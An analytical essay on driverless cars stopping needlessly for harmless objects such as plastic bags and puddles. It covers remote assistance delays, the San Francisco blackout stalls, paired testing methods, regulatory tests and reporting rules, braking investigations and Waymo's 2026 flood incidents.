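A remote assistant can use common sense to judge the bag, but not quickly. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad, so sending a question and receiving the answer takes up to half a second. The assistant also needs time to understand the scene, which Phil Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, puts at tens of seconds or longer in complex cases. In ten seconds at 50 km/h, a car covers 139 metres. A remote assistant therefore can't help with a bag blowing across the road 40 metres ahead, because the car will have passed it or stopped before the answer arrives.

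Remote assistance is close to ideal when a car has already stopped behind a motionless bag, because the question is simple and there is time to answer it. A human assistant can look at the car's pictures and tell it to go ahead, although the assistant, like the car, cannot see whether there is a brick inside the bag.

Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, adds that the car can't be expected to catch a remote assistant's mistakes. If its software can't tell whether a light is red and it asks a person, it has little to check the answer against. The seven companies in Senator Markey's inquiry all claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office counters with an NTSB investigation of a Waymo that relied on wrong information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Outsiders can't work out how often this happens, because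 all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes ask a person to confirm before crossing. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, which left some cars waiting for answers and added to the congestion.

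At a hearing on January 9, Waymo's representative declined to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) published figures in a filing with the state's utilities commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. The commission counts stops that last at least two minutes and in which the car can't proceed without outside help. The cars made 1,593 such stops, and more than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself.

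Waymo cautions that some of these stops had causes other than dark signals, such as congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it appears to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars. The authority also reported that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes and that Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

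Waymo's filing points to a queue of requests rather than a lost mobile connection, which experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) had suspected. The first traffic signals failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them until about 5 p.m., when requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

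A queue like this can form suddenly. Suppose 70 assistants each handle one request a minute. They can keep up with 60 requests a minute, but at 90 the backlog grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting and the next will wait nearly three minutes. Waiting cars also block other cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the outage. He suggests that companies may be handling such surges badly, with poor systems for deciding which request to answer first, and that clearing a jam may require freeing particular cars before others.

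Waymo says its cars recognised dark signals in the vast majority of cases and had a sound rule for crossing them, so poor recognition doesn't explain most of the stalls during the power cut. Many cars stalled because a second rule required them to wait for a person's confirmation. Waymo had introduced that rule in its early days "out of an abundance of caution", and it works only if few cars ask at once. In this respect the power cut was a specification failure, and Waymo responded by changing the rule. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that Waymo's director of product management told city officials the company can now notify the fleet of a regional outage, so that cars "don't even need to reach out" at dark lights.

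The change should shorten the queue, but it also removes a check. Nobody outside Waymo can judge how much the change reduced safety without knowing how often assistants used to answer "no".

A citywide surge of questions about plastic bags is less likely, but a storm that scatters rubbish and branches across the streets could cause one.

### Is stopping a safe default?

When every other option has failed, a driverless car stops in a minimal risk condition. The reasoning is that a stationary car can't run into anything. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Stopping Fails* that this assumes everyone else can adapt to the stopped car. They list 11 incidents from press reports, hearings and official documents. In one, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach. In Austin, Texas, several pulled over in severe weather and partly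 blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Also in Austin, in 2026, one stopped in the path of an ambulance crew heading to a mass shooting.

The list shows that stopping can do harm, but not how often. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small, and it has no count of the stops that prevented a crash. Three of the 11 entries involve the opposite fault, such as driving through an emergency scene or away from police officers. The paper also gives two accounts of one serious case. In the text, a car stops suddenly and pins a pedestrian under a tyre, but in the table, a car drags a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit. Staying still would be the mistake in the first version and the right response in the second, so the case can't be used as evidence for or against stopping.

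One proposed remedy is to make cars better at following directions from people nearby. A system cited in support recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 per cent of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, though only under controlled conditions. If a police officer were present, they could then wave a stranded car over a bag.

For four years Smith has argued that the industry standard should set a minimum requirement for what counts as a minimal risk condition, so that not every halt qualifies. If a car waiting for remote help pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs in level 3 of automation instead of level 4. In practice, level 3 means that a person must be ready to take over. Under his proposal, a car that stops behind a bag in the middle of a street hasn't reached a safe state and still has to pull over, take another route or establish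 that it can drive on.

This objection, like the one against treating every unknown object as solid, applies more to a long wait than to the first few seconds. Waiting can also become much more harmful if an ambulance is stuck behind the car. A planner that always scores stopping as the safe choice, regardless of where the car stops or for how long, ignores such harms.

A default action also works only if something triggers it. Koopman warns that machine-learning software tends to be overconfident in just the situations it hasn't been trained for, so a car may not stop or request help when it should. In Tempe, the software reclassified the object several times in about four seconds. An engineer would see those changes as a sign of uncertainty, but the planner treated each new label as certain, and the car continued at 45 mph.

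## Testing for needless stops before release

A company can find out before release whether its car stops for plastic bags only if its tests include them. Safety tests tend to present dangerous situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out, the car in front braking, or a truck cutting in. A car that stops for everything would pass all of these tests, as would the imaginary car described by Vaicenavicius and colleagues.

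### Pairing each danger with a harmless double

Testers can close this loophole by pairing each danger with a harmless lookalike and scoring the two together. In one run they put a rock in the lane, and in the next an inflated bag of the same size and colour, with the same speed, light and traffic. The car passes the test only if it brakes for the rock and keeps going when it encounters the bag. The scores below are for hypothetical cars.

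| Car | Score on rocks alone | Score on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always stops | 100% | 0% |
| Never stops | 0% | 0% |
| Stops at random half the time | 50% | 25% |
| Stops for 95% of rocks and 10% of bags | 95% | 85.5% |

A car that can't tell a bag from a rock brakes for both with the same probability, p. It passes a pair if it brakes for the rock but not for the bag, and the chance of that is p × (1 − p), which is never more than 25 per cent. Changing the braking threshold can't raise the chance above 25 per cent, so a high score on pairs is evidence that the car can tell bags from rocks.

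Testers need to choose pairs of harmless and dangerous objects carefully. An empty bag and a bag with a brick in it make a bad pair if the car's sensors can't detect any difference between them. A child and a rolling ball are also a bad pair, because a careful driver brakes for both. Good pairs differ in something the car can detect, such as a sheet of newspaper that lifts in the wind and a plank that doesn't, or a cyclist and a picture of a cyclist on the back of a van.

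Testers also have to decide how much braking counts as a failure. A fair pass mark would limit how hard the car brakes and how much time it loses, but still let it slow gently to check the object. Testing with a motionless bag needs a separate run that isn't cut short. Otherwise, a car could do well with drifting bags and still wait for an hour behind a motionless one.

### What official tests require

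The US government included two tests for needless braking in Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking, a system that applies the brakes when the driver fails to. The online text of the federal rules, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, specifies that the car travels at 80 km/h in daylight, once with the driver braking and once without.

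| Test | What the car meets | When the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| Steel trench plate | A plate 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick, lying flat in its path, of the kind road crews use to cover holes | The car reaches the plate or stops short of it |
| Pass-through | A gap between two stationary dummy cars, with 4.5 metres between their nearest front wheels | The car clears the gap or stops before doing so |

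In both cases, the system passes if it adds less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to whatever braking the driver applies. That limit is a little below the gentle braking in the earlier examples.

This limits how hard the car can brake but doesn't forbid it to stop. Each run starts five seconds from the plate, or about 111 metres at that speed. A car that braked from there at 2.4 metres per second squared would stay within the limit and stop about 8 metres short of the plate. Such a run might not count, because the test driver has to hold the speed steady on the approach. A standard for driverless cars would still need a rule about gentle stops, because they also block the street.

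Neither test uses a bag or any other light object. A steel plate has a strong radar echo and hardly any height, which makes it nearly the opposite of a bag, so a system could handle one well and the other badly. The standard also bars test tracks with debris on the surface, presumably to keep results repeatable. Both false-activation tests use a single speed in daylight, while the tests with real dangers cover ranges of speed from 10 to 100 km/h, and some of those with pedestrians take place in the dark.

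NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024, and that November it granted parts of petitions to reconsider it in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). As of August 6, 2026, the requirements were set to apply to vehicles built from September 1, 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. Passing will be weak evidence that a robotaxi avoids needless stops, because the tests check emergency braking while a person controls the speed, and a driverless car's planner may stop the car long before emergency braking would activate.

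Other official texts treat the problem more generally. UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in cars and vans in many countries outside the United States, also requires systems to avoid braking when no collision is imminent. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a broken part, such as a car braking hard because it misread a bag. It leaves developers to set and justify their own acceptable rate of such events. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles appears to come closest to addressing bags. It includes a track test in which the car must not make an emergency stop for something it can drive over, such as a small branch.

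Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, argue that the established standards, including ISO 21448, don't suit driverless cars. These standards check a vehicle's functions in scenarios fixed in advance, they argue, while the behaviour of software built on learned models can vary from run to run. This is a fair objection to the trench plate test, because engineers know the object, speed and distance years ahead and can tune a system to pass without making it any better at recognising harmless things.

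### Searching a planner for over-caution

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) at the University of California, Irvine, built a test that detects only excess caution. Collisions are easy to define, but nobody had written down when a car should keep going, so they first had to decide when a stop is too cautious.

Their answer is what they call a planning invariant. It names a driving situation, a condition on the objects around the car, and the behaviour the planner should keep up as long as the condition holds. For a car following its lane, the condition is that every stationary object lies outside the lane, every pedestrian is off the road and staying there, and every other vehicle is either following or irrelevant. The invariant is then:

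every object meets its condition → the car does not stop

Another form of paired test starts with a scene in which the planner drives on. Testers add objects that should make no difference and check whether the planner's decision changes.

A program called PlanFuzz automates the search. It starts from a simulated scene and adds objects at random. If an object breaks the condition, for instance by sticking out into the lane, the program moves it to the nearest place where it doesn't. It then runs the planner and measures how close the code came to triggering a stop. The scenes that came closest become the starting points for the next round. Measuring closeness helps because a planner usually outputs only "go" or "stop", which doesn't show whether a small change to the scene would make the car stop.

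Wan and colleagues used PlanFuzz to test three planners from Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, running it from 11,912 starting points in eight driving situations. They found nine flaws. Seven made the simulated car stop permanently, an eighth also kept it from reaching its destination, and the ninth caused an emergency stop.

One planner in Apollo kept a fixed margin of 0.4 metres from objects at the roadside. In a narrow lane, this could leave less than the 2.11 metres it allowed for the car, so it treated an empty lane as blocked. Another flaw made the car wait at a four-way stop for parked bicycles, as if they were traffic that had arrived first. A third made the car give up a lane change into an empty lane because it treated a vehicle following behind as an obstacle.

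Wan and colleagues attribute eight of the nine flaws to overly cautious settings or logic, and the other to a probable programming error. Those eight are specification failures, since the planner had the objects' correct positions and followed its rules. They are harder to fix than to find, because engineers may have chosen the margins that cause needless stops in order to prevent collisions. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that shrink as the car slows, but leave the design to later work.

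Wan and colleagues tested planning software in simulation and on sensor recordings from a car that a person drove through a car park. Autoware's planner decided to stop in every frame of those recordings, but the car itself never stopped. This evidence is narrower than UC Irvine's 2022 announcement suggests, which said the researchers had tested how driverless cars react to boxes, bicycles, bins and traffic cones. The planners date from 2022 or earlier, and the researchers had no access to commercial software.

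Wan and colleagues point to a passenger's video of a Waymo that stopped for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. The car called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a roadside crew eventually came out. Because the car's display showed its surroundings correctly, the researchers suspect the planner was at fault, though they note that no official report gives the cause.

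Wan and colleagues excluded objects directly ahead of the car, including plastic bags in the lane, because they don't count stopping for an obstacle as a flaw. Engineers could extend the method to these objects by replacing the condition "outside the lane" with "too light to do harm". In a simulator or on a test track, they would know which objects meet that condition because they put them there. To pass, the planner would need information about weight or material from the perception system. If it receives only a position and a size, it will fail every time, and the engineers will see that the missing information is the cause.

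### A phantom obstacle on the highway

A car can also stop needlessly when it detects an object that isn't there. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated how false objects affect two simple controllers, one for emergency braking and one for keeping a set distance from the vehicle ahead. They inserted errors into the list of objects that these controllers receive, but did not reproduce the lidar signals that might cause such errors.

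The car used emergency braking in 6.1 per cent of 720 runs without errors, always for a real hazard. When a phantom obstacle appeared on the highway, the car did so in 41.8 per cent of runs. In nearly three-quarters of those cases, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds.

Ganiuly and colleagues recorded no collisions in the phantom runs and report no count of rear-end crashes. Their evidence about following traffic is headway, the time one vehicle would take to cover the gap to another. Headway fell below 1.2 seconds straight after the false braking in 38.7 per cent of affected runs. They don't state which gap they measured, but braking widens the gap in front, so it must be the one behind. At 100 km/h, 1.2 seconds is about 33 metres, which is uncomfortable for a driver who has to react to a hard stop but is still a near miss at worst.

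The researchers then required an object to appear in three consecutive frames before the car could make an emergency stop. False emergency braking fell by 63.7 per cent. The rule serves a similar purpose to Uber's one-second delay but is probably much shorter, since lidar typically updates about ten times a second. It also delays braking for real hazards, an effect the study doesn't isolate. In a separate test, the car lost track of the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds and crashed in 27.3 per cent of highway runs because it treated the returning vehicle as new. Requiring three frames for every new object would add to that delay, so engineers should measure how the rule affects both needless stops and failures to brake in time.

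The exact percentages aren't very reliable, because the paper is a preprint and some of its figures conflict. It says braking in the error-free runs never exceeded 6.0 metres per second squared, but later says that 4.8 per cent of those braking events exceeded 6.5. Emergency braking was supposed to start when a collision was less than 1.2 seconds away, yet the closest approach in the error-free runs was 1.6 seconds, so it should never have started. The general finding that a brief false report can cause a hard stop doesn't depend on these numbers, because it follows from how such controllers work.

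Like the methods that filter out simulated ghosts, the three-frame rule won't help with a plastic bag.

### Too cautious and not cautious enough

The October 2026 assessment of Autoware by Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan is good evidence that needless stops and collisions are not opposite ends of a single scale of caution. They tested its latest version in 783 simulated cases covering 14 driving skills and ran nearly all of them three times. The software received the true position of every object, so perception errors did not affect the results.

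One skill tested was responding to a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane. The car drove past without stopping in 84 of the 252 runs. It stopped in the other 168, and in 165 of those (98 per cent) it stopped more than 5 metres short of the vehicle, which Liu and colleagues class as "ultra-conservative". They count 1 to 3 metres as normal, based on the gaps between cars in a queue.

This result shows where the car stopped, but Liu and colleagues didn't judge whether it needed to stop at all. A longer gap can also be useful because it leaves room to steer round the obstacle. More importantly, the car passed because it never touched the other vehicle. To pass a skill in this assessment, a car only has to avoid a collision, so one that had parked 50 metres back would have passed too. The scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative shows excess caution, but it doesn't affect whether the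 car passes.

The same software failed eight of the 14 skills, often by braking late or feebly:

| What happened | Collisions | How the car responded |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk | 78 of 99 runs | Where it braked, it began 1.0 to 3.1 seconds after the pedestrian set off |
| An oncoming vehicle drifted into its lane | 109 of 153 | It never steered away, and it slowed by more than 1 metre per second in only 47 of the collisions |
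| A vehicle turned left across its path | 165 of 297 | In 79 collisions it braked about two seconds late, and in 23 not at all |
| A vehicle merged into a roundabout | 102 of 222 | In 96 collisions it braked at 0.5 metres per second squared or less |

Tests of another skill, responding to a vehicle that cuts in front, show that a car can be both timid and dangerous. Autoware's average braking was between 1.65 and 2.07 metres per second squared in every run, although the braking needed ranged from 0.11 to 4.88. It braked far too hard in most of the easy cases and much too softly in the worst one, where it was lucky to avoid a crash. The car needs to match its braking to the danger, because making it more cautious overall would add needless braking without fixing the weak response, while making it bolder would reduce needless braking but weaken that response further.

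Liu and colleagues also let the car drive about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, in traffic that changed each time. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. It also made needless stops that the fixed cases hadn't revealed. At a small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path to avoid a vehicle that had edged in, and an error left the car stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other. The developers fixed the error after the researchers reported it.

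In another case, the car was turning left on a green light and stopped in the middle of the intersection to give way to a vehicle on the cross street. That vehicle had a red light, but Autoware's prediction software didn't account for traffic lights and predicted that the vehicle would keep going. Autoware's manual already listed this limitation.

Liu and colleagues accept that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. They also tested one commercial product on a track, a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving. It passed all ten cases, which involved a dummy car turning across its path and a dummy child stepping out. All ten cases simulated dangers, so the result doesn't show whether the Tesla also stops for plastic bags.

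### How many bags are enough?

Suppose a car meets 3,000 bags and never stops needlessly. If its true rate of needless stops were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 5 per cent. The company can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, for n encounters without a needless stop, the highest rate p that remains plausible is given by

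(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which works out at roughly p = 3/n when p is small.

The evidence takes longer to collect if the car slips up even once. To support the same claim, the company needs about:

| Needless stops seen | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |

If a car encounters one bag every 1,000 miles (an invented figure), encountering 3,000 bags takes 3 million miles of driving. A fleet of 100 test cars, each covering 30,000 miles a year, would need a year to drive that far. A major change to the software during that year would put the earlier results in doubt. Supporting a weaker claim, that the rate is below 1 in 100, takes only 300 bags and 300,000 miles.

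Showing that a car stops for dangerous objects takes even more driving than showing that it doesn't stop for harmless ones. Suppose the car meets a rock every 10,000 miles, and the company also wants to show that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them. The car would then need to meet 30,000 rocks, which would take 300 million miles. A company that relied on road miles alone would have decent evidence about needless stops long before it had any about missed rocks, and it might be tempted to loosen the braking threshold because of that early evidence.

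The formula also assumes that the encounters are independent and typical of the road. Three thousand runs past the same white bag on the same straight, dry road would provide enough runs for the formula but show very little about how the car responds to a black bag in the rain.

### What simulation and staged encounters can replace

A crew that places a plastic bag on a test track every two minutes can stage 3,000 encounters in 100 hours. The tests use real sensors and real bags, and the crew knows what each bag contains. They can put a brick in some bags, send a child-sized dummy after others, and drive a second vehicle behind the car to measure how close it comes. Staging encounters is also the only cheap way to test how the car responds to rocks.

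Testers have to measure how often bags turn up in traffic, and which kinds, on the road rather than the track, but this takes far fewer miles than a full road test would. The number of needless stops per mile is the number of bags per mile multiplied by the chance of stopping for each one. Counting a hundred bags over 100,000 miles of ordinary driving would give the number of bags per mile to within about 20 per cent, and track tests can measure the chance of stopping. With one bag per 1,000 miles and one stop per 1,000 bags, a car would stop needlessly for a bag about once in a million miles.

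That estimate is reliable only to the extent that the staged bags resemble those found on the road. Suppose the crew stages nine-tenths of the kinds of bag found on the road and the car handles them perfectly, but it stops for 5 per cent of the remaining tenth. Its real rate is then 5 in 1,000, five times the rate that the track tests seemed to rule out. Datasets of odd objects can help a crew decide what to stage. It also makes sense to keep some objects secret from the engineers who tune the car.

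Simulation costs even less, and it lets testers repeat a scene exactly and change only one thing, which they can't do on a road. The correct-label test depends on this, as does comparing two versions of the software on the same 3,000 recorded bags. That comparison can reveal a new fault overnight.

Simulation is weakest at reproducing the bag itself. Liu and colleagues identify two gaps between simulation and reality, in how faithfully the simulator reproduces what the sensors would detect and in how realistically its human drivers behave. They avoided the first by skipping perception, which is reasonable for testing how a car responds to other vehicles. Skipping perception in a test with a bag would leave out half of the question, because the planner would be given the object's identity. A simulator that includes perception has to reproduce how thin, crumpled plastic reflects laser pulses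 and moves in the wake of a truck, and engineers can only check that against real bags.

Recordings from the road avoid this problem, but only until the new software does something the recorded car didn't. Suppose a test car drove over a bag at 50 km/h and the new software, fed the recording, decides to brake. From then on, the recording still shows what the sensors picked up at 50 km/h, but a braking car would have been further back and its sensors would have had longer to observe the bag. The replay can show that the software would have started to brake, but testers need a simulator or a track to find out whether it would have recognised the bag a second later and driven on.

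## Counting needless stops in service and changing the rule

A large fleet in service encounters litter, puddles and roadworks that test crews didn't think to stage. Its recordings could show how often the cars stop for them needlessly, but the companies own the recordings, so everyone else depends on what regulators require companies to report.

### What California counts

Crashes are the easiest events to count. By November 19, 2026, California's public dashboard listed 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles that year, and Waymo's cars were in 536 of them, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Waymo does most of the driverless driving in the state, so its share of the crashes is of little use for comparing it with its rivals.

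Crash figures include a needless stop only if someone runs into the car. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, cites a study of crashes at intersections that found that 58 per cent of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Some of those cars had good reason to brake, but the percentage doesn't show how many.

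Companies testing driverless cars used to report disengagements as well. The DMV dropped that requirement in new rules on April 28, 2026. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it explains that the reports gave little insight into safety because they mixed real failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. Four other reports replaced them:

| Report | What a company must report | Who files it |
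|---|---|---|
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a live traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely | Companies in testing or public service |
| Braking event | A car sheds at least 3 metres per second of speed, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Companies in testing only |
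| System failure | A malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Companies in testing or public service |
| Mileage | Miles driven in autonomous mode | Companies in testing or public service |

A robotaxi that brakes gently for a drifting bag on a 30 mph street does not appear in any of the first three. Even if it brakes hard, its speed is too low for the braking report, and cars in public service are exempt from that report anyway.

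A car stuck behind a motionless bag may not appear either. The stop counts as an immobilization if a remote driver steers the car past the bag, but not if a remote assistant tells the car to go ahead and it drives on by itself, however long the stop lasted. Waymo's assistants mostly advise and Tesla's can drive, so two fleets that got stuck equally often could report very different numbers. Of the 1,593 stops that the utilities commission counted during the power cut of December 2025, only about 60 would have met the DMV's definition.

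The reports also leave out much of what an engineer would want to know. According to the California State Assembly briefing, an immobilization report gives the speed limit, the length of the stop, the attempts to move the car, and whether it blocked emergency crews or stood on a railway, but the briefing doesn't list what the car stopped for. A braking report gives the type of object the car perceived, so if the car mistook a bag for a dog, the report would list an animal. The DMV had proposed that companies explain the causes of each braking event when they apply to change a driverless testing permit, but dropped the idea because the reviews would take too much manual work. It can still ask about particular incidents.

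California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies that run self-driving cars in public service to report immobilizations and mileage every quarter. The first full quarter after the rules changed was July to September 2026, so there is no earlier series to compare it with.

Evidence from San Francisco fills part of the gap for earlier years. In January 2023 the county transportation authority described 911 calls about stalled driverless cars that had blocked lanes for between a few minutes and several hours. The authority thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, since most happened late at night and many people wouldn't think to call 911 about a stationary car. During the power cut, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and waited on hold for 53 minutes on one call. The DMV knew of such stops only from news reports and social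 media.

These records don't separate needless stops from others. In 2023, for example, activists immobilized driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cones were harmless, but engineers can learn little from those stops about how cars respond to litter in the road.

### Counting both errors

A better public measure would include both needless stops and missed hazards per million miles, because a company could improve either number by letting the other get worse.

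California already collects the mileage, but it is harder to find out what each object was. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles and records 40,000 occasions when a car braked or stood still without an obvious reason such as a red light. Reviewers examine 400 of them at random and judge 120, or 30 per cent, needless. That suggests about 12,000 needless stops, or 1,200 per million miles. With a sample of 400, the true rate probably lies between about 1,020 and 1,380 per million miles, a range narrow enough to show whether a new version of the software has made a large difference.

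Random samples don't work for missed hazards. Suppose the same cars drove over or brushed past 200,000 objects, and five of those were dangerous. A random sample of 400 would have about a 1% chance of including any of the five. The company has to search for them, using signs such as a jolt through the suspension, a tyre losing pressure, damage that mechanics find at the depot, or a passenger's complaint. The search will miss some, and a company that searches carefully will find more and so seem to have worse cars than one that doesn't. The company should therefore also publish how it searched.

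Reviewers also need evidence that the car lacked when it stopped. The best evidence often comes from the next vehicle. If a van drives over the bag and flattens it, the stop was needless, but not if the van swerves round it or loses a tyre. The stopped car may record this if its cameras are still running. Companies have an interest in how their own stops are classified, so an outside auditor should check some of the same recordings.

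The two numbers don't settle by themselves which software is better. Here are two hypothetical versions:

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Needless stops per million miles | 1,200 | 300 |
| Missed hazards per million miles | 0.5 | 2 |

At the invented prices used earlier, where a hard stop in ordinary traffic costs 10.5, the new rule saves 9,450 per million miles. If every missed hazard is a rock that does 5,000 of damage, the 1.5 extra misses cost 7,500, and the new rule is slightly better. But if one missed hazard in a thousand is a person, the average miss costs about 15,000 and the extra misses cost about 22,500, so the old rule is much better. A company should therefore report what kinds of hazard its cars missed as well as how many.

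To make the comparison harder to distort, companies should also report how many minutes their cars spend blocking lanes and how long they suspend service. A count of stops doesn't distinguish a two-second stop from a two-hour one. A company can also lower both error rates by keeping its cars in the depot whenever it rains, and a rate per mile wouldn't show this because parked cars drive no miles.

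### The braking investigations

The US regulator has investigated unexpected braking at three companies, and in each case crashes or complaints prompted it to look.

In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. It had received 354 complaints in nine months that cars using driver assistance braked unexpectedly at highway speeds. That is less than one complaint for every thousand cars, and NHTSA knew of no crashes from the problem at that point. The complaints exist partly because these cars are not driverless. An owner sits at the wheel, experiences every false stop and knows whom to blame, while a robotaxi's passenger may not know whether a stop was needless.

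The Cruise investigation followed rear-end collisions and complaints of hard braking. NHTSA closed it in August 2024 after a software recall that fixed what the California State Assembly briefing calls "miscalculations". By then Cruise had lost its California driverless permits over a different failure, in which one of its cars hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet. Cruise never returned to driverless passenger service, so nobody learned how well the braking fix worked there.

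NHTSA began investigating Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in May 2024, after two motorcyclists rear-ended Zoox test cars that had braked suddenly. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles for a software update in 2025, and NHTSA closed the investigation.

The Cruise and Zoox cases show that regulators can treat excess braking as a safety defect and get it corrected. But the public record begins late, because regulators opened an investigation only after two motorcyclists were injured, and the same cars may have braked needlessly many times with nobody close behind.

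### Water: too little caution, then too much

Water on the road, like a plastic bag, is usually harmless to a car, but the harmful cases look much like the harmless ones. A two-tonne car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide floats once its underside is about 25 centimetres below the surface. With 15 centimetres of ground clearance, that means water about 40 centimetres deep. Moving water can push the car sideways at shallower depths, because the tyres lose grip as the water starts to lift the car. From a distance, dangerous water and a still puddle five centimetres deep may look like the same dark sheet.

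In 2026 Waymo's cars made mistakes in both directions:

| Date | Place | What happened | Reported depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 | San Antonio | An empty car slowed, entered a flooded road and was swept into a creek | None |
| Around the end of April | Austin | One car stood in front of a small puddle, while at least two others drove into a flooded stretch and stopped in it | None |
| About May 20 | Atlanta | At least one car stalled in floodwater, and another left its passenger stranded | Near the headlights of one car |
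| November 18 | San Francisco | At least five cars were stuck on flooded streets | None |

The San Antonio case is the best documented. Two flash-flood warnings were in force that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*, and rescuers pulled at least one person from fast-moving water elsewhere in the area. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car was on a road with a 40 mph limit when it detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, and it continued at reduced speed. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the water carried the car into Salado Creek.

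The car had detected the water, so better detection alone would not have kept it out. The recall report describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads, which is a fault in how the software responded to a possible flood. Slowing down is sensible at first if the car uses the time to find out how deep the water is, but it is not enough on its own, because a car that enters deep water slowly still floats.

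Waymo restricted its cars the same day, and four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 driving systems. The interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood, but it did not make the cars better at judging water. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo dated May 11, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and told the company to file an amended report describing it.

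The puddle stop came soon afterwards. On May 5, Futurism described a video from the previous week in which a Waymo stopped in front of a small puddle under an overpass, blocking a lane of North Lamar Boulevard in Austin and forcing traffic to squeeze past. The timing alone doesn't show that the recall caused the stop. The interim measures that Waymo reported limited where and when its cars drove, and didn't include stopping for shallow water. In the same storm, at least two other Waymos drove into a flooded stretch in the south-east of the city, which they should have avoided if the whole fleet had become overcautious about water. However, Waymo may have made software changes that it didn't have to describe in a recall report, and it didn't answer the local television station that showed the video.

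Stopping may not have been a clear mistake at first, because water collects under overpasses and the car may have had no way to measure the depth. As with a motionless bag, the stronger objection is that the car took up a whole lane while it waited and other drivers went round it.

Three weeks later, the interim limits failed to keep cars out of floods in Atlanta. AccuWeather reports that water came close to the headlights of a stalled car, and that a newspaper reporter's Waymo repeatedly tried flooded streets before leaving her stranded on May 20. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities. According to Transport Topics (2026), the company said it was working on "additional software safeguards" and refining how it operates in intense rain.

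On November 18, downtown San Francisco had 58.7 millimetres of rain, the most for that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had already reduced the number of cars on the road, but the mayor said at least five got stuck. One blocked the shallower lane of a flooded street, so nobody else could get through. A passenger at another intersection waited half an hour until remote staff moved her car into the right-hand lane. Waymo suspended the service at about 11 a.m. and resumed it the next day.

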